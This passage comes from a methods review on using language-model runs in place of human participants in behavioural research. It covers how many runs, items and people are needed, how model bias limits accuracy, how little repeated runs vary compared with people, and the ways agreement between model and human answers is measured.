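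In another experiment, the models completed sentences with either a short word or a longer one with the same meaning, such as "math" or "mathematics". People choose the short word more often when the sentence makes the meaning predictable. ChatGPT chose it 26% of the time in such sentences and 20% of the time in neutral ones, a difference that was not significant (p = .10). Cai and colleagues describe the experiment as well powered and conclude that ChatGPT does not behave as people do in this task. But if the thousands of answers had been independent, a six-point difference would easily have been significant. The uncertainty presumably came from variation among the word pairs, so the researchers needed more pairs rather than more runs.

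### What the conclusion is about

| The conclusion concerns | The study needs enough different |
|---|---|
| This model's average on these items with this prompt | Runs |
| This model's answers to other items of the same kind | Items |
| This model's answers however the task is worded | Prompts |
| Language models in general | Models |
| The population that the participants came from | People |

A study may need several of these at once. Suppose rewording the prompt typically moves a model's score up or down by 0.04. A researcher who uses one prompt for 100 runs has an uncertainty of 0.04 from the wording, and more runs with that prompt will not reduce it. Spreading the same 100 runs over ten prompts reduces it to about 0.013.

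Different items can also be less independent than they look. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, asked people and 14 models which of two events in short stories felt longer. They generated 6,684 pairs of stories from 115 templates, or about 58 pairs per template, and note that the effective sample size is smaller than the number of pairs. If the correlation within templates were 0.2 (an invented figure), the design effect would be 12.4, and the 6,684 pairs would be about as informative as 540 independent ones.

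In the worst case, all the items in a set test the same habit. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Fifty followed one pattern: if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets? The answer is 7 hours. Two early versions of GPT-3 solved 15% of the 150 puzzles, and all but one of their correct answers were to puzzles of this type. These models tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the question, so the 50 puzzles provided little more information than a few would have.

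To draw conclusions about language models in general, Lin suggests including roughly 20 or more of them in a mixed-effects model. Lin advises researchers who test fewer than five to describe those models and not generalise beyond them. Even a large collection may contain many closely related models, as in CogGym, where more than a dozen of the 50 belong to the Qwen family. Models from different companies can also resemble each other. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments.

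Wu and colleagues used a mixed model to test whether models matched people better on text than on images. They included effects for the model, the experiment and the paper it came from, since experiments from one paper often share a method. R² was 0.13 higher for text, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.21. The interval is wide for such a large dataset because it reflects the numbers of models, papers and experiments, which are the sample sizes that matter for this question.

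### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed for an average depends mainly on how much a model's answers to the same item vary. The design effect gives these effective sample sizes for 40 items:

| Runs per item | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 43 | 67 | 143 |
| 10 | 44 | 73 | 211 |
| 100 | 44 | 79 | 367 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 80 | 396 |

When *r* is 0.9, nearly all the benefit comes from the first run. Collecting the 4,000 answers from 400 items with ten runs each would raise the effective sample size from 44 to about 440. When *r* is 0.1, 100 runs are well worth collecting, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds little.

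Wu and colleagues tested the effect of more runs with Gemma 4 26B on the text experiments. The average fit with people (R²) was 0.49 with five runs, 0.48 with ten and 0.48 with 50. The 95% confidence interval was as wide with 50 runs (0.42 to 0.54) as with five (0.43 to 0.55), because it reflects the choice of experiments, which extra runs do not change.

Five runs were therefore enough for this average, but Gemma's answers varied only 14% as much as people's. A less consistent model can need more runs, because random variation in its item averages lowers its correlation with people. Suppose the true R² is 0.50 but *r* is only 0.3. The R² would be about 0.34 with five runs per item and about 0.48 with 50. A researcher who compared two models after five runs each could mistake the more variable one for the less human-like one.

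Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or a stopping rule based on precision. For example, a researcher could continue until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale. This takes about 24 runs if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 96 if it is 1. The researcher should fix the rule in advance, because stopping when the result looks right would bias it. Lin also warns that some research software stores replies and reuses them when a request is repeated, so 100 runs may contain only one answer, copied 99 times.

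Some questions take many more runs to answer than estimating an average does. If a model chooses an option on a single item 70% of the time, a researcher needs about 320 runs to estimate that share with a margin of error of plus or minus five percentage points. A rare answer with a 1% chance per run will be missing from a set of 100 runs more than a third of the time, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

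### Whether more runs can offset bias

More model runs reduce random error but not *bias*, the difference between the average a model would give over infinitely many runs and the true average for people.

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proposes collecting more model responses to allow for bias when a model stands in for people. The number of responses in each condition would be

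*N*(model) = *N*(people) × *λ*/(1 − *B*/Δ)²

where *λ* is the variance of the model's responses divided by the variance of people's, Δ is the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect, and *B* is the estimated bias. *B* also includes an allowance for prompts that do not clearly convey which condition they belong to. If *B* is as large as Δ, the researcher should not use the model.

In one of Yang's examples, a survey would need 1,000 people per condition to detect an effect of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With *λ* = 1.2 and *B* = 0.007, the formula gives 1,000 × 1.2/0.86² ≈ 1,623 model responses.

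If bias reduces the effect in the model's data from 0.050 to 0.043, extra responses can restore the lost chance of finding a significant effect, but they do not bring the estimate back to 0.050. If 1,000 people per condition would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the true effect, the standard deviation of individual answers is about 0.4. With 1,623 model responses per condition, the 95% confidence interval around 0.043 would then run from 0.013 to 0.073. With 100 times as many responses, it would narrow to between 0.040 and 0.046 and exclude the true effect of 0.050.

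Yang's own theory includes this limit, since bias sets a "permanent floor" on the model's error. According to the theorems, the rest of the error shrinks with more *training data*, which is different from more runs of a finished model.

The formula also handles some biases badly because it averages them over the conditions. Suppose the model's answers are 0.03 too high in one condition and 0.03 too low in the other. The average bias is zero, so the formula adds no responses, yet the estimated effect is wrong by 0.06, which is more than the effect itself. If the answers are 0.03 too high in both conditions, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one condition's result from the other's, but the formula still multiplies the required number of responses by 6.25.

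Besides using the formula, Yang's procedure starts by comparing 500 human answers with 500 from the model and ends with an equivalence test, which checks whether the remaining difference is acceptably small. However, 500 pairs are too few for the survey example. With the standard deviation assumed above, the estimated bias would have a standard error of about 0.026, so the measured bias of 0.004 would be compatible with a true bias of up to about 0.056. Yang advises using the largest bias in the confidence interval, and since 0.056 is greater than 0.05, the researcher should have stopped at that point.

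Bias also limits how many people a model can replace. Suppose individual people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the model's long-run average is wrong by 0.08. The average of 25 people has a typical error of 0.4/√25 = 0.08, so on this item the model's long-run average is about as accurate as the average of 25 people. Even 10,000 runs would not make the model more accurate than that, because extra runs do not reduce bias.

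For some tasks, a model can match human averages better than a new human sample of the size a laboratory might collect. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 30 to 67 new participants in each. In three of the 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages correlated more strongly with the original human averages than the new participants' did, although in one of these the difference was only 0.01 in R². In most of the others, the new participants matched the original data much better. Without human data, a researcher could not have known in which experiments the model would do better.

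### How many people, and which people

Because model runs cost little, the number of people usually limits the precision of a comparison on a fixed set of items. In the worked example, the difference would have a standard error of 0.012 even with unlimited runs, all of it from sampling people. Halving that error would take 400 people instead of 100.

A sample large enough for an overall average can still be too small for individual items. Bao and Srikumar's 60 participants answered 25 questions each, giving 1,500 answers spread over 250 questions and two points of view, the story character's and the reader's. Each question had about three answers from each point of view. That is reasonable for estimating the average effect of each illusion, but not for deciding whether a model finds the same stories convincing as people do. In the CogGym item about 15, 39, 35 and 41, two of 11 people said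 yes, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who say yes runs from about 5% to 48%. This range still supports the contrast with models that always answered yes, but the 18% figure is too imprecise for a close comparison.

A researcher should not use a model's answers to plan the size of the human sample unless there is evidence that the model's answers vary as much as people's. Because the required sample size is proportional to the variance, someone who used GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.57 from the rule study instead of the human 1.16 would recruit about a quarter of the people needed. Lin warns about this mistake and recommends basing the plan on the number of independent units.

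Recruitment determines which people the results describe. Nunes et al., Bao et al., Hagendorff et al. and Wu et al. all recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Of the 115 people in the rule study, 79 were women, and the average age was 36. Matching this group does not show that a model would match people who avoid online surveys or live in other countries.

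Excluding participants can move the human average by more than its standard error. In the worked example, suppose five of the 100 people were guessing and scored 50%. Removing them raises the average from 80% to 81.6%, an increase of more than one standard error that closes a third of the gap with the model. For a claim about what people can do, it makes sense to exclude participants who were not trying. Researchers should preregister the exclusion rule and report the results with and without the excluded participants.

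It is less clear what to do when a model fails an attention check. Nunes and colleagues excluded three people for failing one and two for incomplete answers, about 4% of the 120 recruited. They applied the same check to the models and discarded 992 of GPT-4o's 3,840 answers, or 26%. A person who fails has probably not read the question carefully, but a model may have misunderstood that particular instruction. In that case, the remaining runs show only how the model answers when it gets the instruction right. Using the same rule for both is procedurally fair, but the remaining answers may not represent each group equally well.

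A newer problem is that some "human" answers may come from participants using chatbots. Hagendorff and colleagues gave 500 people four questions each, then asked whether they had used a language model or another external resource. They excluded the 45 people (9%) who said yes. Some of these people may have used a search engine or a calculator rather than a chatbot, and some who said no may have used a chatbot.

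Even a few undetected chatbot users can distort the human average when chatbots do much better than people. The remaining participants solved 38% of the puzzles, and GPT-4 solved 96%. If 5% of those participants had copied their answers from GPT-4, the others would have solved about 35%. This error would make people look more like models than they are, and recruiting more people in the same way would not remove it.

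Asking participants whether they had outside help, and promising to pay them regardless of their answer, should identify some of these cases. Comparing the online scores with those of a smaller supervised group can show whether the online scores are too high. Human data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 largely avoid the problem, but older items and results are more likely to have been in the model's training data.

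## Whether repeated model runs vary as people do

People often give different answers to the same question, and so do repeated runs of a model. A researcher who uses runs in place of participants needs the runs' answers to vary as people's do. In most studies, answers vary much less between runs than between people. Researchers can fairly easily increase the variation between runs, but it is much harder to make the answers vary for the same reasons that people's do.

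### Where the spread comes from

People's answers vary for two reasons. People differ in what they know, believe and have experienced, and the same person may answer differently on another occasion, perhaps because their attention lapsed or they had no firm answer. In most experiments, researchers ask each person only once, so they cannot separate these two sources of variation.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used data from an experiment in which participants saw words such as "chalk" or "obligation" and chose which of 88 colours they most associated with each. They later went through the words again. One person's two choices for a word were closer in colour, on average, than choices by two different people, so the participants had lasting differences in how they associated words with colours.

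In an invented example, people rate someone's blame from 0 to 100. Their long-run averages have a standard deviation of 20, and each person's repeated answers vary around that person's average with a standard deviation of 10. The variances add up to 20² + 10² = 500, so if everyone answers once, the standard deviation of the answers is √500, or about 22.4. If everyone answers twice, the correlation between first and second answers is 400/500 = 0.8.

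| Invented example | Variance between respondents | Variance between one respondent's answers | Standard deviation of single answers | Correlation of first and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 100 | 22.4 | 0.8 |
| Model runs | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Model runs with more randomness | 0 | 500 | 22.4 | 0 |

All runs of one model with one prompt start from the same probabilities, so the model has no variance between respondents. A researcher could label runs 1 and 2 "participant A" and runs 3 and 4 "participant B", but A's two answers would differ from each other as much as from B's. As Frank suggested, repeated runs are therefore more like repeated measurements of one person than single answers from many people, although a person, unlike the model, may remember an earlier answer.

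One could reasonably argue that each run of a model is like a new member of the population. Developers train models on text by millions of people, so a model's probabilities might reflect how often people give each answer. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, leave open whether a model is more like a population or a single average person. If it is like a population, its answers to each question should vary across runs as much as people's do, and the answers within one run should fit together as one person's do.

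### How much the runs vary

In CogGym, Wu and colleagues compared the spread of people's answers to each item with the spread of models' answers over repeated runs at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. A model can match people's average answers without matching their spread. On text experiments, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 fitted the averages slightly better than GPT-5.2 (R² of 0.55 against 0.51).

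Even GPT-5.2's 72% does not show that its runs behave like a group of people. In the invented example, the standard deviation of one person's repeated answers is 45% of the group's (10 against 22.4), and it would be higher for a more erratic person.

On some tasks, a model's answers do not vary between runs. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate how able someone was, from 1 to 5, after reading a sentence containing "even" or "only". For example, "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is unusually capable. The model rated each of 60 sentences 20 times in each of four layouts of the rating scale, at a temperature of 1. People's ratings averaged 4.31 for "only" and 2.07 for "even". The model's averaged 5.00 and 1.41, and all 2,400 of its ratings for "only" were 5. The model showed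 the same effect as people, but more strongly and without the disagreement among them.

Researchers noticed this uniformity early. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that re-ran well-known psychology experiments on thousands of people. They ran text-davinci-003, the "davinci3" of the grammar dispute, about 1,000 times per study at a temperature of 1. In six of the 14 studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, so they could not do the planned analysis. For example, in every run the model answered that it was wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, whereas 17% of the Many Labs 2 participants called this permissible.

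Uniform answers are not always evidence of a firm opinion. When Park and colleagues asked a model about political orientation, it chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs, but when they reversed the order of the options, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. The model was almost always choosing the last option. Six of the nine uniform answers they tested this way persisted after the reversal.

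Low spread also inflates a common measure of effect size, Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation within them. People tend to judge an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. For this effect, *d* was 0.78 among people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 across the model's runs. If the difference in rating points was the same for both, the runs varied about a twelfth as much as people did.

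Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, found a related problem with factual questions. They gave models questions, such as how many bones an adult has, that 52 people had answered in an earlier study. People's guesses vary widely, and averaging them often gives a good estimate because the errors partly cancel. The median answers from text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were exactly right, and at least the middle half of each model's answers were identical. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suggested that training models to be truthful may have caused it. Because a simulation like this contains hardly any errors, it can't be used to study how a crowd's errors cancel.

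### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more probable, so it is the obvious way to increase the spread of a model's answers. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, tested this on word association, in which a person sees a cue word and says what first comes to mind. They used 490 cues, each answered by about 100 people, and ran three open-weight models 100 times per cue at four temperatures. For "beach", people gave 30 different answers, with 47% of people saying "sand". At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 17 different answers, Llama gave four, and Qwen gave only "sand".

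Rodriguez and colleagues also measured how typical each answer was by counting the people who had given it. They expressed this count as the number of standard deviations above the average for all the different answers people gave to that cue. People's answers averaged 1.67 rather than zero because a popular answer counts once for every person who gives it.

| Temperature | Mistral 7B: different answers per cue | Typicality | Llama 8B: different answers per cue | Typicality | Qwen 32B: different answers per cue | Typicality |
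|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 2.07 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| 1.0 | 14.5 | 1.50 | 6.8 | 1.81 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| 1.5 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 16.5 | 1.41 | 1.8 | 2.52 |
| 2.0 | 33.8 | 0.63 | 27.5 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 2.47 |
| *People* | *38.4* | *1.67* | *38.4* | *1.67* | *38.4* | *1.67* |

People gave 38.4 different answers per cue, and no model reached that number at any temperature. Mistral came close at a temperature of 2.0, but its answers were then much less typical than people's. Across all 490 cues, it used more different words than people did (9,749 against 9,175), which suggests that much of the added variety was noise. Qwen hardly changed with temperature, and Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to one prototypical person who always gives the most common answer. Brousse and Radpour also found that Llama's ratings on a subset of their sentences stayed almost the same from a temperature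 of 0 to 2.

Another approach is to give each simulated participant a different temperature. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, which tests how text-davinci-003 interprets pronouns in stories like "Ada talked with Eva. She...". They drew a separate temperature between 0.2 and 1.0 for each of 24 "participants" in two experiments and 60 in a third, where the answers varied less. But two such participants who see the same prompt and answer with a single token have the same most likely answer, and differ only in how often they give another. The prompts in this study varied with the experimental condition and included the model's own earlier answers, so an early random choice could affect later ones. Those differences came from the experiment and from chance, whereas people already differ before an experiment begins.

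### Giving the model personas

A *persona* is a description of a person that the researcher puts in the prompt. Unlike a change in temperature, it can give each simulated participant a different set of probabilities, and so produce lasting differences between them.

Aher and colleagues showed that changing the names of simulated people can produce consistent differences in their behaviour. They simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. They varied only the players' surnames and titles, across 10,000 pairs of names. Pairs that were more likely to accept $1 were also more likely to accept $2, $3 or $4, with correlations above 0.9. However, the differences were not necessarily realistic. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated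 women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Studies of people have found gender differences in this game, but not always the same ones.

In other early studies, personas made little difference. Park and colleagues repeated the trolley question with random combinations of age, race, religion and education, and the model still answered that the push was impermissible in all 982 runs. Lam and colleagues tried personas with different names and countries of origin and got no more variety in the answers than from changing the temperature.

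When a persona does increase the spread of answers, the researcher should check that the description caused the increase, since any change to a prompt can change the answers. Murthy and colleagues checked this in ten small open-weight models by starting some prompts with a persona, others with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and others with the scrambled words of such a sentence. If scrambled words spread the answers as much as personas do, the extra spread is not evidence of differences between people. No model came close to human diversity with any of these prompts, or at temperatures of up to 2. Models trained further on judgements of which replies were better were generally less diverse than similar models without that training.

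Newer models respond strongly to personas, which creates a different problem. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona included facts about one respondent, such as their country and personal values. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions about attitudes using these personas, then compared the answers with those of the matching respondents.

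They measured how much variance in answers the persona explained, relative to the variance of people's answers. The other columns below follow from this figure and the share of each model's own variance that the persona explained (70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini).

| Variance of answers | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
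| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini produced 89% as much total variance as people did, but most of it lay between different personas, whereas most human variance lies between people who would have similar personas. Someone who used Gemini to study disagreement among, say, Polish women with similar values would therefore find far too little of it. Running the same persona again does not fix this, because variation between those runs was only 12% of the human variance that personas leave unexplained.

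The models' answers correlated at 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the matched individuals. Because the persona contains limited information, even a perfect estimate of the average answer for each profile would correlate with individuals at only √0.19, or about 0.44. The models were closer to the estimated average for a profile than real people with that profile were. This makes the models more useful for comparing broad groups than for simulating individuals.

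A more detailed persona could explain more of the differences between people. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues that gave models rich data about each person, but the correlations between the models' answers and those people's answers averaged only about 0.2. The models also relied heavily on a few details. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential detail for each question, the next most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

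### Using many models as the participants

A researcher can also treat different models as different participants. This deals directly with the lack of variance between respondents, because each model has its own weights and training.

The best test comes from a word-fluency task, in which people have one minute to say as many words beginning with F as they can. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) compared 106 people with 34 models, some of which ran at several reasoning levels, for a total of 45 configurations. Each configuration did the task 106 times, once for each person, with a prompt that gave that person's age, education and number of correct words. Most configurations could therefore match the length of people's lists by following the prompt, so the meaningful comparison was which words they chose.

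People produced 476 different words out of a total of 1,790. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 out of nearly the same total, and GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort produced 158. Newer models were often less varied than older ones. Extended reasoning made Anthropic's models less varied, but GPT-5.2 became more varied as its reasoning effort increased.

Qiu and colleagues then assembled 1,000 mixed panels. For each of the 106 people, they picked one list at random from those that up to 33 configurations had written for that person. The panels averaged 179 different words, compared with about 117 for the 21 configurations that they analysed individually. But even the most varied panel, with 214 words, had fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, and less than half as many as the people.

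The panels fell short because the models used much the same words. For each pair of models, Qiu and colleagues divided the number of words they shared by the size of the smaller vocabulary. This ratio averaged 0.74 overall and 0.90 among Anthropic's models, so adding another model mostly repeated words the panel already had. A panel of 106 drawn from 33 configurations, many of them versions of the same model, also has a much smaller effective sample size than 106 people.

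Panels might do better on other tasks, since one letter in one language is a narrow test. But models differ because of their developers' choices about data and training, not because of the life experiences that make people differ. Even if a panel had enough spread, researchers would still have to show that its members differ in the ways that people do.

### The right spread with the wrong structure

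Suppose a researcher takes 365 completed personality questionnaires and shuffles the answers to each question separately, so that each questionnaire contains answers from many different people. Each question keeps the same average and spread. But agreement with "I enjoy parties" no longer predicts agreement with "I make friends easily" on the same questionnaire, because the two answers probably come from different people. Comparing the spreads one question at a time would not reveal the shuffling.

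Peereboom and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in three OpenAI models. They used two personality questionnaires with 102 questions in total. One measures six broad traits, such as extraversion and honesty-humility, and the other measures four "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty. They gave both to 401 people, kept the 365 who passed their checks, and collected 401 responses from each model at temperatures drawn from between 0 and 1. They used factor analysis to test whether the questions that group together in people's answers also group together in the models' answers.

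In these tests, repeated model runs did not vary as people do. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions in every run, so its answers could not be analysed for groups of related questions. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had too little in common to analyse. On the other questionnaire, the models' answers produced groups of questions that made little sense. The largest group consisted almost entirely of questions worded in the opposite direction to the trait they measure, so it probably reflected the wording rather than personality. The human answers fitted the published six-trait structure only moderately well, but most questions still grouped with others about the same trait.

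Mixing temperatures could have disturbed the structure, since some runs were much more random than others. Peereboom and colleagues therefore collected another 401 responses from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0. They found no sensible structure at any of these temperatures.

The correlations between traits show that average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which would look alarming on its own. But higher cruelty scores went with lower honesty-humility among people (a correlation of −0.33) and with higher honesty-humility among GPT-3.5's runs (0.40). The differences in cruelty scores between runs therefore did not reflect the trait that the questionnaire measures in people.

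Peereboom and colleagues' results are better evidence that runs of one model are not like a sample from a human population than that the models lack these traits, which the researchers suggest is possible. The results don't establish that the traits are absent, because the human factors describe differences between people. One person who filled in the questionnaire 401 times might not reproduce those factors either, despite having a stable personality.

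Qiu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the word-fluency task, even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most human-like model they tested. For 197 words that both people and Claude had produced, they measured how often each pair appeared in the same lists. The human and Claude measurements correlated at 0.22. The human words formed tighter clusters, with more steps between distant words. However, lists from a second group of people would not have matched the first perfectly either, so 0.22 is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly two human groups correlate.

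Personas link a simulated participant's answers together, but more tightly than real people's answers are linked. Suchecki and Florès measured how many independent dimensions the answers to their 15 questions had, on a scale from 1, if the answers all rose and fell together, to 15, if they were all unrelated and equally variable. The result was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. If a few details of the persona determine most of the answers, two simulated people who agree on some questions will agree on more of the others than two real people would.

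As a result, some combinations of opinions that real people hold may never appear in the simulated data. Suchecki and Florès describe a study by Kumagae and Kaneko that measured how far each real respondent's answers to two American surveys were from those of the most similar simulated respondent. In the main analysis, all six models did worse than a simple program that chose each answer independently, with probabilities matching how often people gave it. This is much like shuffling the answers to each question among the respondents.

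## Measuring how closely the answers agree

A model can match people's average answer to a question and still differ from them in how much its answers vary or how they fit together. "Agreement" therefore means little until a researcher says what has to agree. Published comparisons use five main measures, which run roughly from weak to strong:

- *Overall accuracy*: the model and the people get the same share of items right.
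- *Direction of effect*: the difference between two conditions has the same sign for both.
- *Size of effect*: the difference is also about as large.
- *Item-by-item correlation*: the items on which people score higher are also the ones on which the model scores higher.
- *Distance between response distributions*: how far apart the shares of answers on each option are.

### Equal accuracy on four items

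Suppose two respondents answer four questions. One gets the first two right and the last two wrong, and the other does the reverse. Both score 50%, but they disagree on every question.

The same thing can happen with groups of people and repeated runs of a model, where each item has a share of correct answers. In this invented example, items 1 and 2 belong to an easy condition and items 3 and 4 to a hard one.

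| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Overall | Effect (easy minus hard) | Correlation with people | Average gap per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Model P | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| Model Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Model R | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

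All three models have exactly the same overall accuracy as people. Model P does better on the hard items than on the easy ones, so its effect has the wrong sign. Model Q's effect has the right sign but is only a quarter the size of the human effect. Model R's effect is the right size, but within each condition the model does better on the item that people find harder.

The correlation in the table is Pearson's, which for scores *x* and *y* with averages *x̄* and *ȳ* is

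*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

The correlation formula takes the model's scores and the human scores, subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread, so a model can reach a correlation of 1 even if all its scores are too high or its effects are far too small. Model Q, with a correlation of 0.95, is an example. Squaring the correlation to get R² also removes the sign, so Model P, the worst of the three, has an R² of 1 despite its correlation of −1. A researcher who reports R² should check for negative correlations and also give the average gap per item.

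Two sets of answers to an item can have the same average but different distributions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an average of 50 could mean that everyone chose 50, or that half chose 0 and half chose 100. To compare distributions of ratings, Wu and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance*, which is the average distance that answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the length of the scale. In this example, every answer has to move 50 points, so the distance is 0.5. For choices between unordered categories, they use the Jensen–Shannon measure, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

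A model can match the result for a whole sample but be wrong about groups within it. If 60% of one party and 40% of an equally large one support a policy, overall support is 50%. A model that puts the two parties at 90% and 10% also gives 50% overall. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

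A small distance between distributions also doesn't guarantee the right effect. Suppose support among people rises from 50% to 54% after they read a message, and a model gives 52% both times. The model is only two points off in each condition, but it shows no effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found in three datasets that reproducing the pattern of human responses did not ensure accurate effects, so researchers who care about an effect should measure it directly.

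### The right direction and the wrong size

*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), the first version of the study that Hullman and colleagues cite, is the largest test of effect direction and size together. Cui and colleagues took 154 experiments, all based on written or pictured scenarios, from 50 articles in five psychology and management journals. GPT-4 answered as a simulated participant at a temperature of 1, with 1.5 times as many runs as the original study had people.

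The study counted an effect as replicated if GPT-4 produced a significant result in the same direction. By this measure, GPT-4 replicated 317 of 417 significant main effects (76%), but only 39 of 83 interactions (47%), in which the size of one effect depends on another condition. Studies on ethics, race and other sensitive topics replicated less often.

Agreement on size was much poorer. Cui and colleagues converted the main effects to correlations, and GPT-4's were on average 1.43 times the originals. Only 19% of GPT-4's 95% confidence intervals contained the original value, compared with about 78% expected if the runs had been a new sample of people from the same population. The original effect lay below the interval in 51.5% of cases and above it in about 29%. GPT-4 therefore exaggerated many effects and understated or reversed many others.

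Some of the exaggeration may come from the low spread between runs, as in Park and colleagues' study. When two groups are equally large, Cohen's *d* corresponds to a correlation of *d*/√(*d*² + 4). If people show a *d* of 0.40, the correlation is 0.20. If a model shows the same difference in rating points but the standard deviation of its answers is 31% smaller, *d* rises to 0.58 and the correlation to 0.28, about 1.4 times as large. Also comparing effects in the original rating points would show how much of the exaggeration comes from larger differences between the groups rather than from the smaller spread.

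GPT-4 produced a significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found none, so part of the 76% may come from a general tendency to produce significant effects.

Replications with real people make the 76% even weaker evidence of human-like behaviour. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions of success to one set of replications. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition, with a median of 49.3%. The comparison is rough because the experiments were different. But if a simulated sample reproduces published findings more often than new participants do, its answers may reflect the hypothesis implied by the materials rather than how people would behave.

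*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) shows how much measures of agreement can differ within a single experiment. In the original experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and some saw an AI-generated credibility label. Hoq and Weninger gave three models a description of each participant with the same headlines and labels, then analysed the human and model ratings in the same way.

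| | Share of variance explained by the labels | Correlation with people's changes in rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | 0.72 |

The correlations cover 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. All three models moved in the same direction as people. Llama's correlation of 0.72 is fairly high, but its overall response to the labels, in standard-deviation units, was about eight times as large as people's. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes random variation and may account for part of this difference. GPT-5.2 came close to people on both measures, so models do not always get the size of the response wrong.

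### Predicting the results of experiments

Correlation is a more natural measure when a researcher wants to know which of several interventions will work best. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond in each condition and subtracted one condition's answers from the other's.

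The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on an earlier version of the archive, had reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memorised results do not explain the success.

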